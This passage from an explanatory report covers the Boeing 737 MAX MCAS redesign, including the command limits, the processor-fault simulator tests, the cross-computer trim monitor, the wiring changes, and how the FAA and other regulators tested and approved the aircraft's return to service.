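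If the pilot trims only partway back, the commands can add up again. Suppose the false reading swings slowly enough for MCAS to complete a full 2.5-degree command. While the reading is still high, the pilot trims back 1 degree, which leaves the stabilizer 1.5 degrees nose-down. When the reading then falls, MCAS does not move the stabilizer back, because it has commanded no nose-down movement since the pilot's input. When the reading rises again, a second command moves the stabilizer to 4 degrees. The pilot trims back to 3 degrees, and a third command would drive it to the stop. These are the same positions as under the old law, although the false reading now has to fall and rise again before each further command.

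Few faults could cause this. Middle value select suppresses the swings of a single vane, but it works only with two valid readings. The two vanes would have to swing together, or one would have to swing after the other had failed electrically. The aircraft itself could also be pitching up and down. One commenter asked about pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections become synchronized with the aircraft's motion. The FAA answered that the MAX had not been prone to this in its test flights, with or without MCAS, and that the same was true during a false activation.

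For the remaining cases, Boeing added the maximum command limit. The flight control computers compare the stabilizer's current position with its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference reaches a set value, they disable MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight, as they do when the vanes disagree. In the example above, the computers would measure from the level position at the start, so they would detect the accumulated movement despite the half-finished corrections.

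The FAA gives no figure for the limit. It is presumably at least 2.5 degrees at low speed, since a smaller value would shut MCAS off in the middle of a normal command. The FAA does not expect MCAS ever to reach the limit. But it is a good backstop because it is based on the stabilizer's actual position, so it would work even if the software had miscounted the events or returned the trim incorrectly.

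The computers clear the reference position after one continuous minute on autopilot or five continuous minutes of manual flight below the MCAS threshold, probably because the aircraft should be back in trim by then. The autopilot trims the stabilizer itself, and a pilot flying by hand has had five minutes to do so. After that, a new activation starts a new measurement. False activations more than five minutes apart could therefore escape the limit, but only if the pilot had held a heavy column the whole time instead of trimming.

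### What the column has to overcome

To hold the nose up, the elevator must produce at least as much turning effect, or moment, as the misplaced stabilizer. As an illustration, and not Boeing's actual calculation, the condition is:

**a × d < b × r**

Here *d* is how far the stabilizer has moved nose-down from its trimmed position, and *r* is how much nose-up elevator travel the pilot has left. One degree of stabilizer produces a moment *a*, and one degree of elevator produces a moment *b*. Since *b* is smaller than *a*, countering each degree of stabilizer takes more than one degree of elevator.

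The left side has to be smaller than the right. If the two were equal, a pilot with the column fully back could only just hold the aircraft level, and could not climb or pull out of a descent. The FAA says the maximum command limit preserves "maneuver capability", which implies some margin, but it does not say how much.

Both *a* and *b* increase with airspeed, roughly in proportion to each other, so speed alone does not change the balance much, but it does change how hard the pilot has to pull. The pilot must therefore also be able to hold the necessary force, and this second condition may fail first, as it did in the Indonesian investigators' simulator test. The FAA says the new software limits the mistrim enough for the pilot to control pitch with the column alone, without exceptional skill, strength or alertness.

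The column switch on earlier Boeing aircraft kept *d* small in another way. When a pilot pulled back against a runaway stabilizer, the switch stopped it. According to satcom.guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), Boeing had relied on stopping runaways early since the 707, and its safety case assumed a mistrim of no more than 0.6 units on the trim scale. The first version of MCAS overrode the switch, which removed the basis for that assumption without replacing it.

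The new MCAS still overrides the column switch while moving the stabilizer nose-down. Two commenters asked for column switches more like those on older 737s. The FAA replied that such switches would block MCAS just when it is meant to act. That is correct, but it means Boeing gave up a simple and immediate protection for the sake of MCAS. The maximum command limit lets the stabilizer move farther than the old switch did, but it works even if the pilot is slow to react.

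US rules already required something like this before the accidents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25* argues that the first MCAS violated two of them. Section 25.671 requires that pilots be able to counteract probable malfunctions readily. Section 25.672 requires that an aircraft remain safely controllable after any single failure of an automatic system, even at the speed or altitude where that failure is most critical. The argument is strong, because one false sensor reading could lead to a stabilizer position that the elevator could not overcome. The original safety case ruled this out only by assuming that pilots would trim correctly and in time.

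### How far "always" reaches

The FAA says the maximum command limit ensures that crews "always have maneuver capability through control column inputs alone". They should be able to keep the aircraft level without using the trim switches or the switches that cut off the motor. Boeing says on its web page *737 MAX Software Updates* that MCAS "can never command more stabilizer input than can be counteracted" by pulling back on the column. EASA words it more cautiously, saying that the monitoring system automatically stops any unintended nose-down command from which the crew cannot easily recover by hand. This leaves the crew to handle the easier cases.

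The FAA and its advisory board give different accounts of whether the limit on MCAS includes the pilot's own trimming. The FAA says the limit of one table value per event applies only to the nose-down movement that MCAS commands. The board says the limit "includes any manual trim the pilot may apply during an MCAS event", and that it keeps the stabilizer from overpowering the elevator. Suppose the table allows 2.5 degrees, MCAS has moved the stabilizer 1.5 degrees, and the pilot then trims another degree nose-down. MCAS could still add 1 degree under the FAA's account, for a total of 3.5, but would have to stop under the board's because the total is already 2.5.

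The board most likely conflated two separate limits. The maximum command limit does account for the pilot's trimming, because it compares positions regardless of who moved the stabilizer. The FAA's account is probably the better guide, since it is more detailed and explains the two limits separately. Whichever account is right, the limits apply only to the automation. A pilot can still use the thumb switches to put the aircraft out of trim after MCAS and speed trim shut off.

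The computers also measure the distance from wherever the stabilizer was when MCAS first activated. If the aircraft was already badly out of trim nose-down then, the same distance would leave the pilot with less elevator. By saying "always", the FAA therefore seems to assume that the aircraft was reasonably close to trim when the trouble began, which is normal in flight but not certain.

The MCAS limits don't prevent every stabilizer runaway. A fault could make a flight control computer (FCC) send trim commands that bypass the MCAS logic, and Boeing had to add the cross-FCC trim monitor to stop them. EASA reports that damage to one bundle of wires, which carried both power and commands from the cockpit to the stabilizer, could also have caused a runaway. The software can't stop a motor powered through a short circuit, so Boeing separated the wires. The FAA lists wire routing changes in 12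 areas of the aircraft.

Even after these changes, EASA did not consider every remaining stabilizer runaway extremely improbable. It accepted the aircraft because it found Boeing's assumptions about crew reactions reasonable, given the new monitors, checklists and training. It is fair to say that pilots can always counter MCAS itself under normal starting conditions, but this can't be said of every stabilizer runaway, and crews still need a way to stop the motor.

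### Does the crew need to recognize MCAS?

Many commenters wanted a light, message or voice alert in the cockpit to show when MCAS was active. They argued that pilots would otherwise struggle to tell a normal activation from a false one. The FAA declined to require one. It said that the trim wheels beside the pilots' seats turn visibly and audibly whenever the stabilizer moves, and that another alert could distract a pilot recovering from a high angle of attack.

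The turning trim wheels are weak evidence of a fault, because they also turn when the autopilot or the ordinary speed trim is working, and the Lion Air crew had the same wheels. The FAA's answer is more acceptable now because the crew no longer has to identify MCAS to survive it. If the nose starts to drop, a pilot will pull back, and with the stabilizer movement limited, this is enough to keep control until there is time to trim.

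A commenter also objected that some combination of MCAS commands and pilot inputs might still recreate the repeated activations. The FAA replied that the trim switches no longer reset MCAS, so the cycle in the accidents cannot recur. That rules out repeated activations from a stuck AOA reading. For an aircraft that goes through several high-AOA events, the FAA also relies on the maximum command limit, without which the objection would have had merit.

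Lemme's critic on satcom.guru had the opposite worry, that MCAS would start late if one vane read too low, and that a pilot counting on it during a hard avoidance maneuver might stall. Lemme answered that MCAS isn't there to prevent stalls, and that the pilot does not have to push to keep the aircraft from stalling. Lemme has the better argument, and it fits EASA's finding that the MAX is stable without MCAS. MCAS can add at most one limited trim movement, so nobody should rely on it to stop a determined pull on the column.

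### Stopping the motor

If the software fails to stop a runaway, crews use a revised Runaway Stabilizer checklist. According to the FAA, it now covers uncommanded stabilizer movement that is either continuous or inappropriate for the flight conditions. The wording matters because MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts in the accidents, which a crew might not have recognized as a runaway. The steps pilots must memorize now include controlling pitch with the column and airspeed with the thrust levers, and using the electric trim to reduce the force on the column. If the movement continues, the crew cuts off the trim motor with the two cutout switches. As a last resort, they grab and hold the trim wheel.

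On older 737s, unlike the MAX, one cutout switch disconnected only the automatic trim and the other only the electric trim that pilots control with thumb switches. Many commenters wanted the old arrangement back, and some asked for a separate MCAS cutoff switch, so that a crew could stop the automation and still use the thumb switches. The FAA replied that the software now shuts off MCAS when it detects a fault, which leaves the thumb switches working. The FAA's advisory board added that separate switches would serve no purpose under the current checklists, and that crews who improvise with them could make matters worse.

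The reply addresses the failures that caused the accidents, but the board's argument is somewhat circular. Pilots following the checklist use both switches, so they don't need separate ones, but Boeing could have changed the checklist as well. A crew that has to use the cutout switches for some other fault still has only the hand wheel to trim the aircraft.

Turning the wheel can be hard work. One commenter said it takes 15 turns to move the stabilizer 1 degree. The FAA's board reported that, according to Boeing's data, the force needed could exceed 50 pounds within the aircraft's normal and operational range of flight conditions. FAA regulations set no maximum force for the wheel and require only that controlling the aircraft not take exceptional strength.

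The FAA had men and women of different builds tested for strength, and compared the results with the forces needed at different speeds and amounts of mistrim. It also flew tests up to the maximum operating speed, with the stabilizer farther out of trim than any failure of the new MCAS could leave it. The agency concluded that pilots could manage the trim wheel. EASA also found the forces acceptable. However, it relied partly on other authorities' tests to assess one failure in returning the stabilizer to trim, because the pandemic had limited its pilots' access to Boeing's simulator. It planned to finish that work after the MAX returned to service.

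Two commenters suggested extending the flaps to switch MCAS off, so that pilots would not need the manual trim wheel. The FAA said that doing this at high speed could damage the flaps and make the aircraft harder to control. Another commenter proposed a yearly strength test for pilots, which the FAA did not adopt.

The FAA attributes the heavy trim wheel on Flight 302 to a large mistrim combined with excessive speed. The new software limits the mistrim that MCAS can cause, but the crew must still control airspeed. Under the revised checklist, they do this with the thrust levers before the wheel becomes too heavy to turn.

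## What did testing find that the first fix had missed?

The limits on MCAS work only if the flight control computer (FCC) applies them correctly. In June 2019, FAA pilots simulated a processor failure inside that computer, and one of them could not recover the aircraft. Boeing then had to extend its fix from MCAS to the whole automatic trim system.

### The early 2019 software

The first fix, software version P12.1.1, already compared the readings of the two AOA vanes, limited MCAS to one command per event and set a maximum command limit. The FAA's advisory board examined the software records in May 2019 and found no fault with how Boeing and its supplier, Collins Aerospace, had developed the code. The board was highly confident that the software met its requirements.

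However, the board had assumed that those requirements were complete. A review of this kind checks the code against the written requirements, so if they don't include surviving a corrupted processor, software without that protection can still pass. A more detailed safety analysis later led Boeing to change the requirements and produce P12.1.2, the version that returned to service.

### How the safety analysis exposed the fault

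Boeing had assessed the flight control computers and the stabilizer in separate documents. This made it easy to underrate a computer fault that moves the stabilizer, because neither document covered both the fault and its effects. Someone studying the computer might count on the column switch to stop a false trim command, without knowing that the same fault could disable the switch.

After the accidents, Boeing wrote an integrated safety analysis of the Speed Trim System, including everything that feeds into it and everything it drives. According to the FAA, this let its reviewers trace a failure through one document instead of several at once. Engineers can start with one component and work out what happens if it fails, or start with a dangerous outcome, such as a runaway stabilizer, and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

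The FAA's advisory board found that the early drafts contained inconsistent probabilities and lacked a formal analysis of trim failures combined with failures of the spoilers, the panels on the wing that reduce lift. Boeing supplied the missing work, and the board accepted the final version, dated August 2020.

An analysis on paper can't establish whether a pilot would cope with a fault it identifies. In *Senate Hearing 116-501*, the transcript of a July 2019 U.S. Senate session, the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, said that reviewers of the safety assessment had found an "extremely remote" failure. He said that after the two accidents, the FAA put pilots in a simulator to verify the assumption that they could recover from it.

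### The processor tests

*Newly stringent tests spur major software change for 737 Max* (Gates, 2019), a Seattle Times article that drew on sources at the FAA and Boeing, gives the fullest account of those sessions. Two FAA test pilots and a pilot from the FAA group that evaluates aircraft from an airline's point of view prepared 33 scenarios. Each simulated a rare fault in which bits in a processor flip from one to zero or zero to one. Cosmic radiation, which is stronger at high altitude, can cause this.

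The testers flipped five bits at once and treated this as a single fault, assuming that one cause might corrupt all five. They picked the bits to reproduce some of what the accident crews had faced. In one scenario, the first flipped bit falsely signaled that MCAS was engaged, the second moved the stabilizer nose-down, and the other three added complications.

The false MCAS signal did a lot of harm by itself because it disabled the column switch and selected the faster motor speed, as a real activation does. At that speed, the stabilizer would move from level to its nose-down stop in less than 16 seconds.

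On the first run, the pilots recovered by following the runaway stabilizer procedure, but they felt the recovery had taken too long. FAA guidelines assume that a pilot starts to respond within three seconds if the autopilot is flying and within one second in manual flight. The pilots then repeated the scenario and deliberately waited before responding. This time one of the three lost the aircraft. An FAA source told Gates that this pilot was the one representing a typical airline captain. Bahrami confirmed to the senators that several pilots recovered and "one or so" did not.

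Early press reports gave a different explanation. The Air Current reported that the broken processor had become overloaded with data and that the thumb switches for the trim had stopped responding. Engadget's *FAA discovers another potential risk with the Boeing 737 Max* (2019) cited a CNN source who said the pilots had struggled to recover "in a matter of seconds". A person familiar with the tests told Gates that the processor had not slowed down, and Peter Lemme, the former Boeing engineer, said the overload story had never made technical sense. Gates's version is more convincing because it is more specific and fits the advisory board's later description of processor and memory faults. In every version, the pilots had trouble recovering quickly enough.

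### From "major" to "catastrophic"

Boeing had rated this failure "major", two levels below "catastrophic". That rating allows a manufacturer to rely on the crew to handle the problem. After the simulator tests, Boeing and the FAA reclassified it as catastrophic. As Gates explains, FAA rules don't allow any single fault to have a catastrophic outcome, so Boeing had to remove the danger and couldn't just argue that it was rare.

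Lemme and Dwight Schaeffer, a former senior manager in Boeing's electronics division, both considered the scenario wildly improbable because five specific bits would have to flip at the same time. Gates's source said the fault had never occurred in 200 million flight hours on older 737s with the same computer.

They are probably right about the odds, but the service record of older 737s is weaker evidence than it looks. Those aircraft have no MCAS signal that disables the column switch, so pulling back on the column would have stopped the same false trim command. A harmless fault might also have gone unnoticed.

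The test can't show how often airline crews would fail, because it involved three pilots and a deliberate delay. Gates does not report how long they waited. But one pilot lost the aircraft despite knowing about the fault in advance, which casts serious doubt on the assumption behind the "major" rating that crews would recover. Boeing had similarly misjudged how crews would respond to a failure of the original MCAS.

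### Why a limit inside MCAS could not help

In this scenario, a corrupted processor was sending a trim command that no control law had calculated. Both AOA vanes could be reading correctly, in which case the split vane monitor would detect no fault. The limit of one command per event restricts only MCAS commands, and MCAS had not activated. The maximum command limit is measured from the stabilizer's position when MCAS first activates, so it would probably have had no starting point.

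Adding more limits to the same program would not have solved the problem either. A fault that corrupts a command may also corrupt the check on it if both run on the same processor, so the check had to run on a different one.

### Checks inside one computer

Each flight control computer has two processors, which the FAA calls Lane 1 and Lane 2. Lane 2 calculates the trim commands and determines whether MCAS should engage. Lane 1 can block Lane 2's output, and Boeing gave Lane 1 two new checks.

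The first concerns the signal that MCAS is engaged. Lane 1 now passes it on only if the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. (Control wheel steering, a mode in which the pilot steers through the autopilot, must be off too.)

The second is a software copy of the column switches. Lane 1 blocks a trim command from Lane 2 if the command is in the opposite direction to the elevator and the elevator is past a set position. Boeing set this threshold slightly beyond that of the mechanical switches, so that the software acts only if a mechanical switch has failed. Lane 1 does not block nose-down trim while the MCAS signal is on, because blocking it would defeat the purpose of MCAS.

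The scenario from the June tests could still get past both checks when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up, the conditions in which MCAS had activated in the accidents. If a fault in Lane 2 produces both a false MCAS signal and a nose-down command, Lane 1 passes on the signal because the flaps and autopilot are as they should be for MCAS. The signal then exempts the nose-down command from the second check. The FAA says only that the first check makes a false signal less likely.

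### The cross-FCC trim monitor

Gates reported that Boeing could have fixed the fault by changing the checks within one computer, but chose to use both computers. Fortune (2019) also reported in August that the new software would use the second computer to solve the June problem. Since the 1980s, the 737's automatic trim had relied on one computer at a time. Lemme called the change "a huge deal" and said Boeing should have designed the system that way from the start.

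The cross-FCC trim monitor works as follows, according to the FAA.

1. One computer is in charge of automatic trim or the autopilot, and the other is on standby.
2. Both calculate what the trim command should be. The standby computer switches to the same input data as the computer in charge.
3. Each computer compares its own result with the trim-up and trim-down signals that both computers are actually sending.
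4. A counter in each computer runs up while the signals and the calculation differ, and back down while they match.
5. When the counter reaches one second, the computer that has found the mismatch takes over the Speed Trim System, unless it is already in charge. It also sends a signal to Lane 1 of the other computer, which then blocks the trim commands from its own Lane 2.
6. If the blocked computer's autopilot was on, it disconnects with the usual light and sound. The pilots may still be able to use the other computer's autopilot.

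At the MCAS rate, the stabilizer moves 0.27 degrees in one second, about a tenth of the largest MCAS command. A pilot can easily offset that with the column. An intermittent fault would take longer to trip the monitor, because its counter runs back down while the fault is absent.

The monitor checks only the computers' arithmetic. If both computers use the same wrong AOA value, they will produce the same wrong command, and the split vane monitor has to find the error. Gates's sources had described a different plan in 2019, in which each computer would use its own set of sensors and neither would act if the results differed.

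Two computers that are working properly can disagree if they use separate data. In a late 2019 Bloomberg article, *Delays in Boeing Max return began with simulator near-crash*, Levin quoted Lemme's warning that data might reach one computer a fraction of a second before the other. A similar problem occurred during Boeing's development flights, when a warning light labelled STAB OUT OF TRIM came on because the computers had received different input data. Boeing revised the software.

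Sharing data reduces such false alarms but makes the computers less independent. For example, if the standby computer copied a false MCAS signal, it might calculate the same false command and detect no mismatch. The standby computer therefore checks whether the other computer's MCAS activation is reasonable before following it. Boeing also added a monitor for the elevator commands that the standby computer takes from the other computer while the autopilot is on.

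A faulty computer might also block the healthy one. The FAA and Boeing tested this in simulators with airline crews, in scenarios where one computer sent a false trim command and falsely reported a fault in the other. The healthy computer presumably still detects and blocks the false command, so the pilots lose automatic trim but keep control of the aircraft.

The monitor does not run when both computers' autopilots are flying the aircraft together, or during automatic landings and go-arounds on aircraft equipped to continue them after a failure. At other times it needs two working computers, so airlines may no longer carry passengers with one computer out of service. The software tests the switches that block a faulty computer at every power-up and after every landing, because a broken switch could otherwise go undetected until the crew needed it.

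A badly damaged computer may be unable to signal its own failure, so if the monitor has tripped, the STAB OUT OF TRIM light comes on once the aircraft has landed and slowed below 30 knots. The checklist then prohibits another takeoff.

These changes were much harder to build than the first fix. John Hansman, an aeronautics professor at MIT, told Levin that graduate students could rewrite MCAS in a couple of days, but that their work wouldn't satisfy the FAA. Linking two computers raises new questions, such as whether a short circuit in one could disable the other through the connecting wire. Lemme estimated that ten test scenarios might become a hundred. Boeing had hoped for approval by October 2019, but the FAA did not give it until November 2020.

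### The wiring

When the FAA reviewed the rest of the stabilizer control system, it found that some of the wiring violated section 25.1707 of its regulations, which requires enough space between certain wires that damage to them can't create a hazard. The FAA adopted the rule in 2007, so it applied to the MAX but not to earlier 737s.

The wires that carry the signal to arm the trim motor were too close to the wires that carry the commands to control its direction. A short circuit that connected both to another live 28-volt wire could have set the motor running with no command from the pilots or the computers. Boeing rerouted the arming wires in 12 areas in the electronics bay and the tail.

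EASA says the problem was found by a common mode analysis, which looks for single causes that can make several supposedly separate parts fail together. Testing the wires one by one would not have revealed it, because each wire could be in perfect condition. EASA believes Boeing and the FAA should have caught the problem in the original certification, since the separation rule already applied.

### Safety without a deadline for the crew

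The processor tests and the accidents led the FAA to the same design rule, that safety must not depend on how quickly the crew reacts to any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system. The rule appears twice in the FAA's list of seven issues. The pilots in the June tests knew the correct procedure, and better training would not have changed how far the stabilizer moved while they waited.

After the cross-FCC trim monitor stops a false command, the crew still has to hold the nose steady and trim the aircraft again. But the stabilizer is no longer moving, so a slow response doesn't make the problem worse. The FAA concluded from the integrated analysis and the simulator tests that no failure of the Speed Trim System requires immediate action or exceptional skill.

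The rule protects only against "foreseeable" failures, meaning those that someone has thought of. Boeing's original analysis missed the danger of a processor fault, and the June tests revealed it only after the first fix had passed its software review. The rule also covers only the stabilizer. A bad AOA vane can still make the airspeed readings unreliable, and the FAA's advisory board noted that the checklist for this begins with steps that pilots must perform immediately from memory.

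## How did the FAA test and approve the redesign?

An American aircraft maker must produce the evidence that its design is safe. In its summary of the review, the FAA notes that Boeing developed the data and ran the analyses and tests for the redesign, unless stated otherwise. The agency oversees that work, examines a selection of the data and can repeat any test. It then decides whether the design complies with each rule, a decision called a compliance finding.

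The FAA can let selected Boeing employees make findings on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, the panel that had examined the original certification, wanted the FAA to ensure that these employees worked without undue pressure and could talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment. The FAA delegated no findings for the new MCAS and display software, and its own staff ruled on the test plans, test reports, safety analyses and software documents. Staff from other offices helped the one that normally oversees Boeing.

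Boeing first proposed a certification plan, which listed the rules affected by the change and how Boeing would show compliance with each. For each test, it submitted another plan explaining why it had chosen the test conditions. Before the test, an inspection had to confirm that the aircraft or simulator matched the documented design. Boeing then ran the test and wrote the report for approval.

The FAA could therefore object both before and after a test. But Boeing still proposed most of the tests, and its plan could leave out dangers its engineers hadn't thought of, so the FAA had to look for those itself.

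### The FAA's own share of the testing

The FAA spent more than 60,000 staff hours on the review over 22 months, with more than 40 engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff working full time. About 50 of those hours went on its own flight or simulator tests. It also analyzed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator testing, which is about 80 hours for every hour it tested itself. (Another passage in the same summary calls all 4,000 hours flight testing, which is probably a slip.)

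The number of test hours is a poor guide to what testing can find, though 50 seems low for a model that had crashed twice. FAA pilots exposed the processor fault in a few simulator sessions in June 2019, and that discovery changed the design more than anything else after the first fix. The FAA clearly used some of its 50 hours well, but the discovery also suggests that more independent testing might have been worthwhile.

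Boeing did not repeat every test on every version of the MAX. It argued that the versions were similar enough for flight tests of the 737-7, the shortest, to apply to the others, and for simulator results for the 737-8 to apply to the 737-9. This seems reasonable for flight control software, since the versions differ mainly in length.

A joint team from the FAA, EASA and Transport Canada audited the software in four rounds, according to the FAA's Technical Advisory Board. Boeing and its supplier Collins had to resolve the findings of each audit before the next could begin. They developed the software to Level A, the strictest standard for aircraft software. Boeing also had to write a set of higher-level requirements and trace them to the diagrams from which Collins developed the code. This made it easier to check what the software was supposed to do, which the board had taken for granted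 in its May 2019 review. The board agreed that the few known software problems remaining at the end posed no safety risk and could wait for a later update.

### Four airline crews

The Indonesian investigators had asked Boeing and the FAA to reconsider what an average crew could be expected to do. Test pilots know an aircraft much better than most of the people who will fly it, so Boeing and the FAA had four airline crews, each a captain and a first officer, handle failures in an engineering simulator. Three crews came from the United States and one from abroad, all from airlines that flew the MAX. FAA test pilots, operations staff and specialists in human factors (the study of how people use equipment) helped plan and run the sessions, and EASA and Transport Canada sent observers.

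Boeing chose seven scenarios that it expected crews to find hard to detect or manage, and the FAA accepted them:

- one vane with an error of less than 5.5 degrees, too small to trip the split vane monitor
- one vane with an error of 40 degrees
- a vane that breaks off just after the aircraft reaches the speed at which the pilot raises the nose for takeoff
- a false Mach number while the crew abandons a landing and climbs away
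- a false reading of the aircraft's pitch
- a flight control computer that sends a false trim command and wrongly reports a fault in the other computer, with the autopilot on
- the same computer fault in manual flight

Each crew flew at least four of the seven scenarios. They did not fly all seven because the sessions were too short and because a crew that had just handled one failure would have been better prepared for a similar one. Nobody told the crews what to do. The observers wanted to see whether the crews acted as Boeing's safety analysis assumed, whether the design led them into errors that the analysis had missed, and whether they could manage the workload. The FAA was satisfied on all these points, but its summary does not give each crew's results.

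Four crews with four scenarios each made 16 runs, an average of between two and three crews per scenario. Suppose one crew in five would lose control after a particular failure. Even if all four crews faced it, the chance that they would all cope would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent. With only two crews it would be 64 percent, so the evaluation would probably miss the problem. If half of all crews would lose control, the problem would be much harder to miss, because the chance that all four would cope would be only 6 percent.

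The evaluation could therefore reveal a badly confusing checklist or a workload that most pilots couldn't handle, but it couldn't show that crews would rarely fail, let alone that they would meet the reliability standard for aircraft equipment. The pilots also knew they were being tested and presumably expected something to go wrong.

The small sample would have been a much bigger problem with the original MCAS, which depended on pilots reacting quickly. With the redesign, the evaluation mattered more for the other effects of a faulty angle-of-attack vane, such as false airspeed readings and warnings soon after takeoff.

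A second group of pilots tried the revised checklists and the proposed training at London's Gatwick Airport in September 2020. The American, Canadian, Brazilian and European authorities ran this evaluation together, with their own pilots and airline pilots of varied experience. The United Arab Emirates' aviation authority had asked for pilots with few flying hours to take part, and the FAA replied that the group had included one such pilot. The evaluators identified three possible improvements to the checklist for unreliable airspeed.

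### The Technical Advisory Board

The FAA also wanted a second opinion from people who had no part in certifying the first MCAS, so it used a Technical Advisory Board of twelve members. Eight came from the FAA, one of whom left the agency in September 2019. Two came from the Volpe Center, a research center in the same government department, and one each from NASA and the US Air Force. The members included test pilots, a software certification specialist and a former Boeing 767 captain who had studied how pilots react to surprises. The board reported to the head of the FAA's aircraft certification service and worked separately from the office that oversees Boeing.

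The members had some independence from Boeing, but they based their conclusions on material that the company presented to them between May 2019 and October 2020. They flew in Boeing's engineering simulator and used maneuvers from a Boeing test plan, but added others, including wind shear escapes and flight at the aircraft's maximum design dive speed.

The simulator had a fixed base, so it could not reproduce motion, and it lacked cockpit noise and some other cues that pilots get in a full training simulator. This made it better suited to checking how the software behaved than to judging how a startled crew would cope. The forces on its manual trim wheel also differed from those in the aircraft, so the board could not evaluate them there and relied on a Boeing report of flight test data and analysis.

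The board set eleven tasks to complete before the MAX returned to service. Five concerned the engineering, including the processor fault and the gaps in the safety analysis. Another concerned an error involving the automatic trim monitor in Boeing's analysis of a low-altitude stabilizer runaway. The board wanted to know how Boeing had made the error, because the same cause might have produced others. It also asked for an audit of how Boeing develops and checks design changes.

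The other six tasks concerned checklists and training, and they varied greatly in importance. One corrected a label in a table. Another asked the FAA to consider merging the unreliable airspeed checklist with the checklists for AOA DISAGREE and disagreeing airspeeds, which both simply send the crew to it. The board thought a single checklist would be clearer, but it closed the item without the merger because it concluded that pilots could manage the separate checklists with better training.

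By November 2020, the board had accepted the outcome of all eleven tasks and found the design safe and compliant. It had also listed eight tasks that could wait, on the grounds that they went beyond MCAS and mostly applied to the older 737 NG as well. Four of these were still open:

- Boeing was to give the alerts for disagreeing airspeeds and AOA values an appropriate priority.
- Boeing was to consider adding a step about the autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically, to the checklist for failed stabilizer trim.
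- The FAA was to work with other countries on the training that airline pilots need.
- The FAA was to consider extra training in the use of trim for pilots of all large aircraft.

The first of these is the most relevant to the accidents. Both alerts are amber cautions, but they require the crew to perform steps immediately from memory. The board noted that current rules reserve red warnings for conditions that need immediate action. The 737 NG's long service record offers some reassurance, since its crews have used the alerting system for years. But the accident crews faced a confusing mix of alerts, and this task left part of that problem unsolved.

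The board could close a task even if Boeing had not changed every aircraft. For example, it wanted AOA DISAGREE to appear on the head-up display, an optional glass screen in front of the pilot. It closed that item after the FAA's Seattle office confirmed the change during certification of the 737-10, and left the decision about existing aircraft for later.

The FAA's rule on cockpit equipment assumes that qualified crews know how to use it. The board could not verify what training airlines around the world required, so it declined to say how their pilots could be expected to interact with the equipment. It also concluded that Boeing had been optimistic in estimating how often crews would mismanage the trim. These doubts weaken any argument for the redesign that relies on a typical crew, and strengthen the case for limiting MCAS itself.

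### From proposal to directive

The FAA grounded the MAX with an emergency order on March 13, 2019. To let it fly again, the agency had to approve the new design and then issue an airworthiness directive requiring airlines to make the changes. The FAA published a proposed directive on August 6, 2020, and received about 230 submissions, most of them from individuals.

Many commenters objected to the design, such as the number of sensors or the cutout switches. Others objected to the rules the FAA had applied. The agency had classified the redesign as neither a "substantial" nor a "significant" change, so Boeing had to meet the rules under which the FAA had first certified the MAX, some of which were older versions of current rules. The families of the Flight 302 victims and the air traffic controllers' union objected to the MAX's exemption from parts of the current rule on cockpit alerts,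 and the union wanted the directive's cockpit changes to comply fully with that rule. The FAA answered that the alerting system was largely the same as on the 737 NG, which had proved safe in service, and that the unsafe condition lay in MCAS.

That answer is less convincing for the alerts than for MCAS. The 737 NG's record shows that crews can usually work with the system, but NG crews did not face those alerts while MCAS was pushing the nose down. The FAA's better argument was that eliminating the repeated MCAS commands removed most of the workload, leaving the crew more time for the alerts.

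The British Airline Pilots' Association wanted ordinary airline pilots involved in certification. It argued that such pilots might have found the weaknesses in the new engine display of the 737 that crashed at Kegworth, England, in 1989. The FAA replied that its own test and operations pilots, and airline pilots from several countries, had taken part in approving the new MCAS.

Boeing also objected to the FAA's statement that safety must not depend on the "timeliness" of a crew's response, and asked the FAA to clarify it, since every emergency procedure calls for some promptness. The FAA kept the word, answering that control of the aircraft had depended on timely action under the old design but no longer did. If the FAA had weakened the statement, Boeing could more easily have gone back to relying on pilots' quick reactions.

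None of the comments led the FAA to change the new software or wiring. The final directive differed from the proposal mainly in small corrections to two checklists. In one, the FAA changed "or" to "and" in a line telling crews what to do if the captain's and first officer's altitude readings were both unreliable.

The public comments probably came too late to have more effect, since the design was already nearly finished. Boeing had completed its certification flight test report on the new software on July 10, four weeks before the FAA published the proposal. The FAA did answer the objections with reasons, some of them good.

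On November 18, 2020, the FAA lifted the grounding order. Directive 2020-24-02 took effect two days later and replaced the emergency instructions of November 2018. It required airlines to install the new flight control and display software, reroute the trim wiring, adopt the revised procedures and test the AOA sensors. Each grounded aircraft also had to make a test flight before carrying passengers. US airline pilots had to complete special training, including a simulator session, before flying the MAX. Boeing had to build the same changes into new aircraft before delivery.

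### What investigators had recommended

The NTSB had made seven recommendations in September 2019. In the first, it asked the FAA to have Boeing account for all the alerts and indications a MAX crew might face when Boeing assumed the crew would respond quickly and correctly. The FAA answered that it had reviewed the safety analysis with this in mind and tested the revised procedures for workload. In its comments on the proposed directive, the NTSB saw "positive progress" on this recommendation.

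The NTSB's other six recommendations went beyond the MAX. It wanted the same check on other airliners and asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators to the issue. It also asked for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that help crews identify a failure when many alerts sound at once. In November 2020, the FAA was still developing its plans for other aircraft and promised to consider the remaining proposals in future research and rules.

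The FAA gave a similar answer to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which had made twelve recommendations. It described ten of them as matters for future policy, including judging every change to an old design by its effect on the whole aircraft and having manufacturers set up safety teams independent of their designers. The FAA said it had already applied several of these ideas to the MAX, for example through the integrated safety analysis and by making all the compliance findings itself. The panel had also asked the FAA to recheck the MAX against three rules, on the autopilot, the flight manual and stall demonstrations, and the FAA said it had done so.

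It was reasonable for the FAA to approve the MAX without first rewriting its general rules, which takes years and the cooperation of other countries. But much of the review's added strictness came from choices the FAA made for this one project, and as of November 2020 it had not committed to handling the next major design change the same way.

The Indonesian investigators had asked Boeing to design for a wider range of pilots. The FAA replied that the new MCAS tolerates both long and short presses of the trim switch, and that the need for the runaway stabilizer checklist should now be "extremely improbable". EASA was less confident and did not put every remaining stabilizer runaway in that category. The FAA may have meant only runaways that MCAS or the flight control computers could cause.

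### The data the public could not see

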